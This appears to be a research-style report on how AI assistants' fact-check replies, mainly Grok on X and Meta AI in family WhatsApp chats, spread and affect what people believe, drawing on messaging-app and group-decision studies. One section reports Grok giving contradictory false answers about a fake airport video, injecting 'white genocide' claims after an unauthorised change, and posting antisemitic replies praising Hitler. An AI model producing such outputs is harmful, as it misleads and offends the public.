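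An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had over 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted that it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. When he asked, Grok contradicted him. Other users then tagged Grok 353 times under the video and got 312 answers. Some denied that the airport had been destroyed, while others, sometimes within the same minute, described the damage as real. Several placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's answers endorsed the claim that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport.

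Twelve relatives in a family chat all read the same reply, but two people under the airport video could each ask Grok and get opposite answers. No single answer became common knowledge, although the thread was public. Readers who saw several of the replies might have noticed the contradictions and trusted none of them. But anyone who wanted proof that the airport was in ruins could have picked a reply that said so and shared a screenshot.

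The replies probably reached only a small part of the video's audience. If each had received 44 impressions, the total would have been

312 × 44 ≈ 13,700,

or 0.2% of the video's views. Replies under such a popular post may well have done better than that, but they would have needed hundreds of times as many impressions to match the video.

DFRLab found that the Community Note changed Grok's answers almost at once. The earliest screenshot showing the note dates from 2:39 pm, and by 2:40 Grok was citing it. Grok then used the note as evidence against the video 67 times, although a few replies still called the footage real. Grok was more consistent about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel, saying in more than 170 replies that it couldn't verify this.

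### Answers that depend on human fact-checkers

ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* shows a similar dependence on human work during the larger war that began on 28 February 2026. ASL19, which publishes the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, reviewed a year of Grok replies that mentioned the service. The number of these replies rose from three on the day before the war to 147 on its first day and 214 on its second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times, in 17 languages.

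Many of those replies concerned a missile strike that killed 160 children and five staff members at a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Some posts on X claimed that footage from the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited Factnameh's findings to people who asked. The danger in this case was that people would dismiss something true, and a Community Note could not have helped by confirming the original post.

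The review can't show how often Grok was right during the war, because it includes only replies that cited a professional fact-checker. ASL19 says that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material. But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact also saw Grok use published fact-checks in August 2026, when it correctly debunked two false claims by citing Full Fact articles that were already online. In a study of 15 AI models and more than 6,000 political claims, described in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models also did better when researchers gave them good evidence.

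So Grok's earliest answers about a new claim come when it has the least human work to draw on and there is no Community Note to contradict it. Someone who asks a day later is likely to get a better answer, but the earlier replies stay in the thread. Newer models may reduce the problem. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested several popular chatbots with 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared in the previous eight months, and found that the chatbots did surprisingly well. But fact-checkers already knew about those stories, so the test is weaker evidence of how chatbots would handle a video that is an hour old.

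### When the assistant itself becomes the news

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to people who hadn't asked about it. These replies are among its best known, but they were not failed fact-checks. AFP reported that xAI, which makes Grok, blamed an "unauthorized modification".

In July 2025 Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies, some of which praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and apologised a few days later, blaming an update to the code around the model rather than the model itself. The update had been live for 16 hours and, according to xAI, made Grok prone to echo other users' posts, including extremist ones.

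If that explanation is right, the public setting helped cause the failure as well as expose it. In a private chat, an assistant mostly responds to one person. In a thread on X, it also responds to posts from strangers, some of whom may be trying to provoke it. A change to the assistant affects every thread at once, so thousands of people can see the same fault on the same day. The airport answers, by contrast, varied, so readers had some chance of noticing that something was wrong.

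Incidents like these show why a public assistant's typical reply is a poor guide to the harm the assistant can do. Most of Grok's posts that day probably had tiny audiences, but people had reason to share the worst ones. Many who shared them were condemning them, so the spread of these replies doesn't show that they persuaded anyone. Deleting a reply also doesn't remove screenshots of it.

### What readers come to believe

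In a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently when they knew the answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Readers on X always know which assistant has replied, so the results with Grok named are the better guide to what happens there.

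He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, found less sign of a political divide. They built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1, one using left-leaning news sources and the other right-leaning ones, and told each to reflect its sources' outlook. In the first study 412 Americans used both chatbots, and in the second 293 people chose one. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and then rated their trust in it again.

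| Average change in trust | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines, first study | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| True headlines, second study | +1.09 | −1.02 |
| False headlines, first study | −0.78 | +0.45 |
| False headlines, second study | −0.85 | +0.27 |

People followed the chatbot's verdict whether or not it shared their politics, with one modest exception. In the first study, when a true headline clashed with someone's views, a chatbot they saw as politically distant raised their trust in the headline less than a closer one did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the split over Grok, because participants in this study had never encountered the chatbots before, whereas many Americans already have an opinion about Grok and its owner, Elon Musk. When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning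 one, so many people on a real platform may rarely ask an assistant from the other side.

For true headlines, a wrong verdict did about as much damage as a right one did good. If x is the share of verdicts that are right, and we ignore cases where the chatbot couldn't decide, the first study's figures balance when

0.93x = 0.96(1 − x),

which gives x ≈ 0.51. A chatbot that is right about true headlines only half the time would, on average, do nothing for people's trust in them. The study's chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of true headlines, comfortably above that point, but they were under instructions to consult professional fact-checking sites where possible.

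Neither experiment shows how persuasive a fact-check remains when the person it contradicts posts an angry reply beneath it, as can happen on X.

### What readers are willing to share

An AI fact-check could limit a false claim's spread by making readers less willing to share it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

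ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it got three right and four wrong, and was unsure about 13. Overall, its fact-checks did not significantly change how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones when deciding what to share. Human fact-checks increased the difference between the percentages of true and false headlines people were willing to share by 9 percentage points, mainly because people became more willing to share true ones.

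The overall result for ChatGPT combines two effects that roughly cancelled out. People were 11 points more willing to share true headlines that it had correctly confirmed, but also about 10 points more willing to share false headlines when it was unsure. The second result rests on only two headlines and is barely significant. If it holds up, cautious answers can sometimes do harm. Some readers may have taken "I don't have any information on this" as a sign that the story could be true.

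Other participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict. Those who looked were 29 to 39 points more willing to share a headline, whatever the verdict. This doesn't show that the fact-checks caused the sharing, because people probably looked up headlines that already interested them, which they would be most likely to share anyway. The same could be true of people who tag Grok.

The chatbots in He and colleagues' study were far more accurate than ChatGPT 3.5, but the study measured trust, not sharing. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested whether a chatbot, static text or a set of links affected people's willingness to share false claims in India, Singapore and the United States. All three made people slightly less willing to share them, by 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations, so the chatbot was no better than the simpler options. None had a significant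 effect in the United States, where the study coincided with a national election campaign.

Participants in these experiments said what they would share, but people may act differently when a real post makes them angry. Participants were also asked about sharing the headline rather than the AI's answer to it. A woman who stops believing a rumour after reading Grok's reply might not repost the rumour, but might send a screenshot of the reply to the family chat where she first heard it. A study that measured only her willingness to share the headline would miss that she had spread Grok's answer.

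## What do messaging-app studies show about false claims in groups?

When someone sends a screenshot of Grok's reply to a family WhatsApp chat, X can no longer count how many people see it, and WhatsApp can't read it. To study messages on WhatsApp, some researchers have joined public groups through invitation links, and others have asked people to donate copies of their chats. Almost all of this work concerns rumours that spread without an AI's help, so any conclusion about AI replies is an inference.

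### How a message gets from one group to another

WhatsApp chats have no feed that chooses posts for people, so a message reaches a new group only if someone sends it there. People who belong to several groups connect them. Suppose the grandmother sees a video about garlic water in her choir's group and forwards it to the family. She may be the only person in both groups, but any of her relatives can now send the video to their own colleagues or neighbours.

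*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) mapped links among public political groups, treating two groups as linked if they shared a member. In India, 93% of the 5,839 groups formed a single network, in which groups were about three steps apart on average. The largest network included 65% of groups in Brazil and 55% in Indonesia. Anyone with an invite link could join these groups, so family chats are probably less connected.

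WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so it can't search them for false claims and has instead tried to control forwarding, regardless of the messages' content. In July 2018, after rumours led to lynchings in India, it began testing a limit on forwarding of 20 chats at once, or five in India (Fortune, 2018). It extended the limit of five to everyone in January 2019. A message that has passed through a chain of about five people now carries a double arrow and the label "forwarded many times", and since April 2020 people have been able to forward such messages to only one chat at a time. The company said its earlier limits had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. WABetaInfo later found that test versions of the app let people send any already forwarded message to only one group at a time.

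The studies below are all about WhatsApp, and their results may not carry over to Telegram, which is more open. Telegram allows groups of up to 200,000 people and doesn't encrypt group chats end to end.

### What people forward

Early research used public groups because researchers could join them. Resende and colleagues studied political groups in Brazil during a national truck drivers' strike and the 2018 presidential campaign, and found that false images spread widely between groups. According to Melo and Vieira's team, a fact-checking agency examined the 61 most popular images in those groups and found that only 10% were true.

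Political groups during an election are an extreme case. Daniels, a WhatsApp vice-president, wrote in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that over 90% of messages in Brazil were between two people and that most groups had about six members. Donated chats come closer to ordinary use, though they leave out the smallest groups. *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (Nemani and Garimella, 2026) covers 5.5 million messages from 4,818 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh around the 2024 election. Only about 10% of the groups were explicitly political, and about 1% of the messages carried the "forwarded many times" label.

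*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) used a similar collection from the same state, with about 5.2 million messages. Half of the groups had more than 100 members. WhatsApp records how many times people have forwarded each message along its chain, and these counts roughly indicate onward spread.

| Forwards so far | Messages | Ratio to the row above |
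|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,629,277 | |
| 1 | 803,607 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 179,204 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 70,262 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 34,192 | 0.49 |
| 5 or more | 74,037 | |

If groups are of similar size, the ratio is an estimate of R (new readers per reader). For the last row, suppose that the ratio has some constant value q from the fifth forward onwards. Then

74,037 = 34,192 × (q + q² + …) = 34,192 × q/(1 − q),

which gives q ≈ 0.68.

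Across the whole table, 24% of messages had been forwarded at least once, which gives an R of 0.24 and would add about a third to a message's audience. For messages that had already been forwarded four times, an R of 0.68 would triple the remaining audience. R rises because messages that nobody wants to pass on drop out early, leaving the ones people like to forward, not because the same message becomes more contagious as it travels. The estimate is crude, because it misses copies sent to individuals and treats text pasted into a new message as an original.

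Many of the most forwarded messages in private WhatsApp groups contain misinformation. In *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024) collected 1,391 private-group messages labelled "forwarded many times", donated by men from an Indian village, Indonesian students and a more varied set of Colombians. Misinformation made up 26% of the messages in India, 30.5% in Indonesia and 10.5% in Colombia. These percentages cover only the most forwarded messages, so they don't show how much of everything the participants read was false.

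In Indonesia, 16 of the 28 health messages were false. One of the false messages recommended raw papaya juice as an instant cure for dengue fever, and another recommended onions for snake bites.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how far false messages travel compared with others. They knew when a message appeared in each donated group but not who had brought it there, so they inferred the likely paths from the timing. They then fitted a simple tree in which each group passes the message to b further groups, for h rounds, so the last round has about bʰ groups.

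| Type of message | b | h | Groups in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | about 560 |
| Other viral messages | 3.47 | 4.77 | about 380 |
| Unlabelled messages | 2.85 | 4.50 | about 110 |

A small difference in b grows over several rounds. The paper's headline result is that harmful messages, a category that also includes hate speech and propaganda, reach about five times as many people as normal ones. However, a fact-checker had classified only messages that were already viral, so much of that gap reflects the difference between viral and ordinary messages. In a fairer comparison, harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as other viral messages.

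The ranking is more reliable than the sizes. Even the figure for unlabelled messages is far too high for a typical message, because the method excluded any message that appeared in only one donated group. In tests on simulated data, the method also overestimated the depth of short chains by 17% to 25%.

### Why limits slow a message more than they stop it

A forward limit changes one of three numbers that determine how a message spreads between groups:

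new groups per group = members × share who forward it × chats each of them sends it to.

If 2% of the people who see a message forward it, a forwarding limit of five chats lets the message spread from a group of 104 people to up to about 10 new groups (104 × 0.02 × 5), and a limit of one chat to about two. Even with the one-chat limit, the number of groups roughly doubles at each step. In groups of 12, the same limits allow up to 1.2 and 0.24 new groups, so the message would die out under the one-chat limit. A limit can therefore stop a message in family-sized groups but only delay it in large ones, at least until most of them have seen it.

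Melo, Vieira and colleagues simulated a rumour spreading through their networks of public groups. Limiting forwarding to five chats instead of 256 slowed the spread by a factor of at least ten, but a very contagious message still reached almost everyone. This is nearly guaranteed in the basic version of their model, because nobody ever loses interest in the rumour. When they limited the rumour's lifetime, a rumour lasting 100 rounds reached more than half of the people, and shorter-lived rumours reached fewer.

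People do lose interest in real messages quickly. Of the images that appeared in at least two groups, 80% were gone within two days. A delay could therefore prevent a good deal of spread, since a rumour about an election matters less once people have voted. It would do less against the garlic-water video, which could circulate for years. Garimella and colleagues found health rumours and scare stories that fact-checkers had debunked every year since 2016.

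People can also get around the forwarding limits. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. They found that 59% of the duplicates of content WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times" had no such label. For instance, a video that someone saves and uploads again looks like a new message.

### Seeing fewer rumours without believing fewer

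In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested how rumours on WhatsApp affect people by reducing some users' exposure to them. The study involved more than 700 users in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group of them switched off automatic downloads of images, video and audio, and agreed not to open any by hand. They could still read text.

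A few days after the election, participants saw four true and four false headlines and said whether they had come across each one and whether they believed it. Those who had avoided media recalled fewer false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations, and the drop for true headlines was much smaller. Judging by what people remembered, the intervention mainly reduced exposure to false rumours.

The intervention didn't detectably change political polarisation or how accurately people judged the headlines. The average may hide opposite effects, because people who had been getting political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while those who rarely got any became worse, possibly because they lost some of the real news that had helped them recognise false stories.

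In their slides for *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025), two of the researchers called this study low-powered, meaning it could have missed a modest effect. A larger experiment, *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, followed in Brazil, India and South Africa, with a final sample of 2,220. For four weeks, participants either avoided media or limited themselves to a few minutes of WhatsApp a day. Again, they encountered less misinformation and less news, but their judgements of accuracy and their political attitudes hardly changed. They felt better, especially if they spent the time offline.

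These results suggest that how widely a rumour spreads is a poor measure of how much it persuades people. Someone may believe a rumour on first hearing it from an interviewer because it fits what she already thinks. Repeated exposure may also fail to persuade people who reject the rumour each time they see it. However, the experiments covered a few weeks of an election campaign, when people had already heard a great deal about the candidates. A claim about garlic water might have more effect on someone who has never thought about the subject. The experiments also restricted media but not text, which is what an AI assistant usually produces in a group chat.

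### How rarely anyone objects

Researchers have found very few corrections in real groups. Annotators working with Garimella and colleagues read up to ten messages before and after each viral post. Among 275 false posts, they found only one or two corrections (the paper is unclear about which). Professional fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the 275 claims, but nobody in the groups had posted a fact-check.

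Most forwarded messages get no reply, whether or not they are true. In *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), a study of public WhatsApp groups used by Venezuelan refugees, only 5.2% of forwarded messages received a reply. At that rate, 275 posts would get about 14 replies of any kind, which makes one or two corrections less surprising. Some people may also have objected later, or in a private message to the sender.

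Garimella and colleagues cite earlier research that points to social pressure and status differences, which could make people reluctant to correct someone in front of a group. This differs from the fear of looking ignorant that seems to have stopped Indian villagers from asking questions, though both lead to silence. So the aunt's nephew was unusual in objecting at once.

### What a correction does when someone makes one

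Badrinathan and Chauchard (2024), in *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"*, tested corrections with about 5,100 people in India. Participants saw screenshots of an invented WhatsApp group in which one user posted a rumour. Some participants also saw a second user object. Some objections cited an authority, such as India's Election Commission or a fact-checking service, while others merely said "I don't think that's true, bro", as the two researchers explain in an article for ThePrint (*Fake news is here to stay. But it can be countered easily*).

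People who saw a correction believed the rumour substantially less than those who saw no reply. This held even for some beliefs closely tied to religious or political identity. Citing a source strengthened the effect in only a minority of cases, and then only slightly. Badrinathan and Chauchard concluded that whether somebody objects matters more than how well they support the objection.

Altay, Andı and colleagues, including Badrinathan, got weaker results in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (2025). In March 2021, they showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw no comments. The other two groups saw a short user comment debunking each of four false posts, and for one of these groups the comments included a preview of a fact-check from a news organisation.

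The table shows the change relative to people who saw no corrections.

| | Belief, no link | Belief, with link | Willingness to share, no link | Willingness to share, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −1.2% | −8.2% | −1.8% | −8.4% |
| Brazil | −5.7% | −6.9% | −11.2% | −7.4% |
| India | −5.0% | −10.8% | −5.7% | −11.6% |

The only statistically significant results were the two from India in which the correction included a link. The link seems to have roughly doubled the effect there, but the difference between corrections with and without a link was not significant in any country or in all three combined. Participants couldn't click on the link, so the experiment tested only the effect of seeing it.

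### Why the two experiments differ

Chance may explain part of the gap. Altay and colleagues had about 330 people in each group in each country. In India, an unlinked correction lowered belief by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 3, with a p-value of 0.26. The margin of error is about 0.14 either way, so the true effect could be zero or a reduction as large as 0.22 (about 15%). The earlier experiment had far more people in one country, so it could detect smaller effects.

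The claims also differed. In the United Kingdom, average belief in the false posts was only about 0.85 out of 3, where 1 means "not very accurate", so a correction could reduce it only slightly. Many of the Indian rumours from 2019 were much more widely believed. In the researchers' survey of Facebook users, about three quarters believed that drinking cow urine can strengthen the immune system. But average belief in Altay and colleagues' Indian sample was about 1.5, high enough for a correction to lower it substantially, so low belief can't explain the weak results there.

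The setting probably mattered as well. An objection in a small group chat looks like one acquaintance answering another, while a comment under a Facebook post may come from anyone. By March 2021, people had also spent a year reading arguments about COVID-19 and may not have learned much from one more comment. Altay and colleagues used English posts in India, which could have drawn a different kind of participant. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so we can't say which matters most.

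If a correction works by expressing doubt, the same doubt might make a true story less credible, as Badrinathan and Chauchard warn in their article for ThePrint. Altay and colleagues found that correcting false posts didn't make people more suspicious of true posts elsewhere in the survey, but they didn't test mistaken objections to true posts. Nobody knows how many relatives the aunt will persuade if she writes "I don't think that's right" under an accurate reply from Meta AI.

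### When the sender is someone close

Participants in both experiments read messages from strangers. In a family, the sender's identity may matter more than the content of the message. In Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025), an interview about a later study by Badrinathan, Chauchard and others, the interviewee said that misinformation spreads through communities "where trust is personal". Children learn to defer to their elders, so they don't question what a parent or uncle forwards.

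Close ties can help a correction in the same way. In *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp*, Pasquetto and colleagues argue for corrections from close contacts and members of a person's own group. If they are right, the grandmother's objection to garlic water could be more effective than a stranger's link to a fact-check. Their argument also fits the conformity research, in which people followed members of their own group more than outsiders.

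*Don't Talk to Strangers?* (2025) surveyed Brazilian internet users twice during the pandemic and found that people in WhatsApp groups with strangers were more likely to hold false beliefs about COVID-19. This is only a correlation, and people who already held such beliefs may have sought out those groups.

A trusted organisation can sometimes correct false claims in place of a trusted relative. In 2020, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu worked with a civil society group in Zimbabwe that sent its newsletter subscribers WhatsApp messages correcting COVID-19 misinformation, with the timing randomised. Recipients scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on factual questions about the virus. However, the subscribers had chosen to hear from this organisation and received the messages individually, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a correction works during a family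 argument.

### An AI reply as a correction, a claim and a forward

None of these studies included an AI reply like the one Meta AI gives to the cousin's question, which corrects the garlic-water rumour. Since so few people correct false messages, the reply's main advantage may be that the group sees a correction at all. A cousin who would never tell her aunt that she is wrong might be willing to ask an assistant, which then contradicts the aunt for her. This is an inference, and the aunt may recognise the question as an indirect way of disagreeing with her.

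If one short expression of doubt produces most of a correction's effect, the nephew had already achieved much of that effect before his cousin tagged Meta AI. The AI's reply might then add little, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuades by making many factual claims, which suggests otherwise. The two results are compatible because a source mostly adds authority to an objection, whereas a longer reply can give reasons. It is also unclear whether relatives would treat Meta AI as a peer, an expert or neither.

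If the AI's reply is wrong, it enters the group as a new claim. It answers a question a relative has just asked and, unlike a rumour forwarded from the choir, has no forward label. The double arrow is meant to tell people that a message didn't originate with a close contact, but it doesn't warn them about a mistake in a new AI answer.

People can also share a reply outside the group. If it spread like the average message in Liu and colleagues' data, and into groups of the same size, it would reach about 16 readers instead of the family's 12. A reply that people found especially useful or funny could spread much further. Being text probably wouldn't limit its spread, because among messages that appeared in several groups, Liu and colleagues estimated that text and images spread similarly and video only slightly more.

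When someone copies an AI's reply into another chat, it appears under her own name, with no forward label and perhaps no mention of AI. The recipients may then trust the AI's words as they would a friend's. Many people already send AI-written text to others. In a US survey from November 2024, reported in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), 45.7% said they had used generative AI in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else.

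No study appears to have measured whether AI-written text spreads further in messaging groups than text written by people. The nearest evidence is Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, which examined more than 2,000 viral items from WhatsApp groups in rural India between August and October 2023. Garimella found fewer than a dozen items made with AI, mostly images and videos, and no text that he could identify as AI-written. But he notes that such text is hard to recognise, and the tools and their popularity have changed enormously since then. The count is therefore almost no guide to how much AI text people forward today.

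Rumours also affect whether a group gets AI answers. Namibia Fact Check (2025) describes a chain message that has circulated since about July 2025, despite fact-checkers' debunks. It repeats the false claim that AI reads everyone's chats and urges people to switch on Advanced Chat Privacy. That setting blocks tagging the AI, so a family that followed the advice would get no AI reply to the cousin's question about garlic water.

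## Does a group catch an AI's mistake or repeat it?

Suppose Meta AI answers the cousin's question by wrongly telling the family that garlic water can replace blood pressure tablets. Any of the twelve relatives could catch the mistake, but they could also repeat it to one another until it sounds like common sense. In one experiment, groups followed bad AI advice more often than individuals did when the answer was hard to check. But in a much smaller experiment, groups followed it less often than individuals did on puzzles whose solutions people could explain to each other.

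### The chance that someone objects

Say eight of the relatives read the reply properly, and each has a 10% chance of spotting the mistake. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

But the others benefit only if that person speaks up. If people who notice say so 30% of the time, each reader objects with probability 0.03, and the chance of an objection is

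1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22%.

That is still about twice the 10% chance that the cousin would have noticed on her own. The group's advantage disappears if fewer than about 13% of those who notice speak up. Garimella and colleagues found few corrections, so real groups may fall below that rate, but nobody knows how many members had noticed the false posts.

The calculation also assumes that the relatives don't all miss the same mistakes. If all eight did, the chance that anyone notices would fall back to 10%. One relative who knows the subject can raise that chance a lot. If a cousin who works in a pharmacy has a 60% chance of spotting the mistake and the other seven have 10% each, someone notices 81% of the time.

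In an older study of automation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automated system had failed to flag, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. If each crew member had an independent 50% chance of noticing a problem, a pair would have caught 75%. Perhaps each person left the checking to the other, or both left it to the machine. Training people about these errors made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the system had missed.

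More readers also means more mistaken objections. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), individuals overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so overriding the AI added a mistake more than twice as often as it fixed one. Suppose Meta AI answers 100 questions in a group chat and gets 10 wrong, and each of the eight readers has a 1% chance of objecting to a correct answer. The group would object to about two of the ten wrong answers and seven of the ninety right ones. Relatives who see that most objections are mistaken have some reason to ignore later ones.

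### Mistakes that everyone shares

A *correlated error* is a mistake that many people share because it came from the same source. Suppose twenty employees each estimate the cost of an office move, and their manager takes the average. Each estimate has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

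[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If twenty people make independent estimates, each with variance σ², the variance of their average is 0.05σ². If their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5 because everyone has read the same AI estimate, the variance is 0.525σ², about ten times as large. The average is then only as precise as the average of 1/0.525 ≈ 1.9 independent estimates. Adding more people would hardly help, since even the average of a thousand estimates with this correlation is no more precise than the average of two independent ones.

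However, twenty employees who ask the same model in private will also make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the average is 0.43σ². Showing everyone one shared answer would then raise that variance by about a fifth, far less than the tenfold rise over independent estimates. These correlations are invented, and no experiment seems to have measured the private and shared correlations on the same task. But private answers do make people's judgments more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI as a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to an AI made people's choices converge, although the AI's tendency to side with each user pushed their choices apart.

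People in that second study also made smaller errors on questions with a right answer, so accuracy matters as well as correlation. Suppose the AI halves each employee's error variance but leaves a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. Every employee is now more accurate, yet the variance of the average is 0.26σ², about five times what it was when they worked independently. The manager would do better to collect the estimates before anyone sees the AI's. The aunt needs only the most accurate answer she can get, because she isn't averaging estimates.

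People's mistakes are correlated even without AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) combined individual cancer diagnoses into artificial committees that decided by majority vote. People working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Three voters with that accuracy and independent errors would be right

3 × 0.678² − 2 × 0.678³ ≈ 75.6%

of the time, but the committees managed only 70.5%. AI help during the task reduced the study's measure of shared errors from 47.1 to 25.7, presumably because the AI corrected some mistakes that many people were making. Part of that drop may simply reflect fewer mistakes overall. A shared source can therefore remove common errors as well as create them.

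Asking several AIs doesn't fully solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba found that advice from three AIs made people more accurate than advice from a single AI in two of their three tasks, but advice from five brought no further improvement.

### How people end up copying one another

In an *information cascade*, people copy earlier choices and set aside their own knowledge. Economists showed in the early 1990s that this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose the relatives vote one at a time, in front of everyone, on whether garlic water can replace the tablets. Each starts with only a private hunch that is right two times out of three.

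1. The aunt's hunch is yes, so she votes yes.
2. The uncle's hunch is also yes, so he votes yes. If his hunch had been no, it would have cancelled hers, and he would have gone with his own.
3. The grandmother's hunch is no. The two votes before hers make the odds 4 to 1 in favour of yes, and her hunch only reduces them to 2 to 1. She votes yes.
4. The nephew's hunch is no too. He knows that the grandmother would have voted yes whatever she thought, so her vote tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and votes yes, and so does everyone after him.

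Two early hunches have decided the vote, because a cascade like this starts the first time a pair of voters agrees. Each hunch is right two times in three, so both members of a pair are right 4/9 of the time and wrong 1/9 of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The family therefore ends up in a wrong cascade one time in five, and adding relatives doesn't lower that rate. If eleven relatives wrote down their hunches before anyone spoke, the majority would be wrong only 12% of the time, and less often in a larger family.

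Now suppose Meta AI answers first and everyone knows it is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. A single contrary hunch can't outweigh those odds, so the first relative to vote follows the AI. The rest can all endorse its answer without any of their hunches making a difference, and the family is wrong 20% of the time, as often as the AI.

But each relative would also have followed Meta AI after asking it privately, so in this simple model the group setting adds no mistakes. The harm comes when a later reader of the thread counts the endorsements as eleven separate opinions. A cascade can end quickly when someone has better information. If the cousin from the pharmacy is right 95% of the time, her odds of 19 to 1 outweigh the AI's 4 to 1, and relatives who know where she works should follow her.

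### Visible ratings

Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how other people's choices affect popularity in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs, while others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight copies of the site, each with its own download counts.

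When visitors could see the counts, the hits were bigger and harder to predict, because they differed from one copy of the site to another. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could rank almost anywhere.

One vote can influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied about 100,000 new comments on a news-sharing site and randomly gave some of them a single fake upvote or downvote. A fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect, because other readers offset it with upvotes.

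If families behave the same way, an early thumbs-up from the grandmother could lead others to approve of a wrong reply from Meta AI, while the effect of an unfair complaint about a good reply might not last. But both studies measured what strangers liked, so they don't show whether visible approval makes people believe something false.

### Other people's estimates

Two well-known experiments on questions with correct answers reached different conclusions. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. The students worked in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. When they could see one another's estimates between rounds, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate.

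*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an experiment in which people in online networks of 40 could revise their estimates after seeing those of their contacts. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate, because the people furthest from the truth tended to revise the most. When one central person was connected to everybody else, the group moved towards that person's estimate, even when that made the group less accurate.

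People's estimates converged in both experiments, but only one showed the average improving. The other, by Lorenz and colleagues, had only twelve groups, which may have been too few to detect a modest improvement. Their finding about confidence may matter more for a family than the average does, since relatives who have come to agree through discussion are less likely to check the answer.

An AI reply in a group chat resembles Becker's central person, because everyone sees it. By that analogy, the result would depend mainly on how accurate the AI is. But Becker's central person had no more expertise than the others, and people might shift their answers further towards those of an AI they consider knowledgeable.

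### Groups and individuals with the same AI advice

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 people in the United States to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, an algorithm that several US states have used for this purpose. Some people decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom with one or two partners and had to agree on an answer.

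| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Gave the correct answer | 55.3% | 57.8% |

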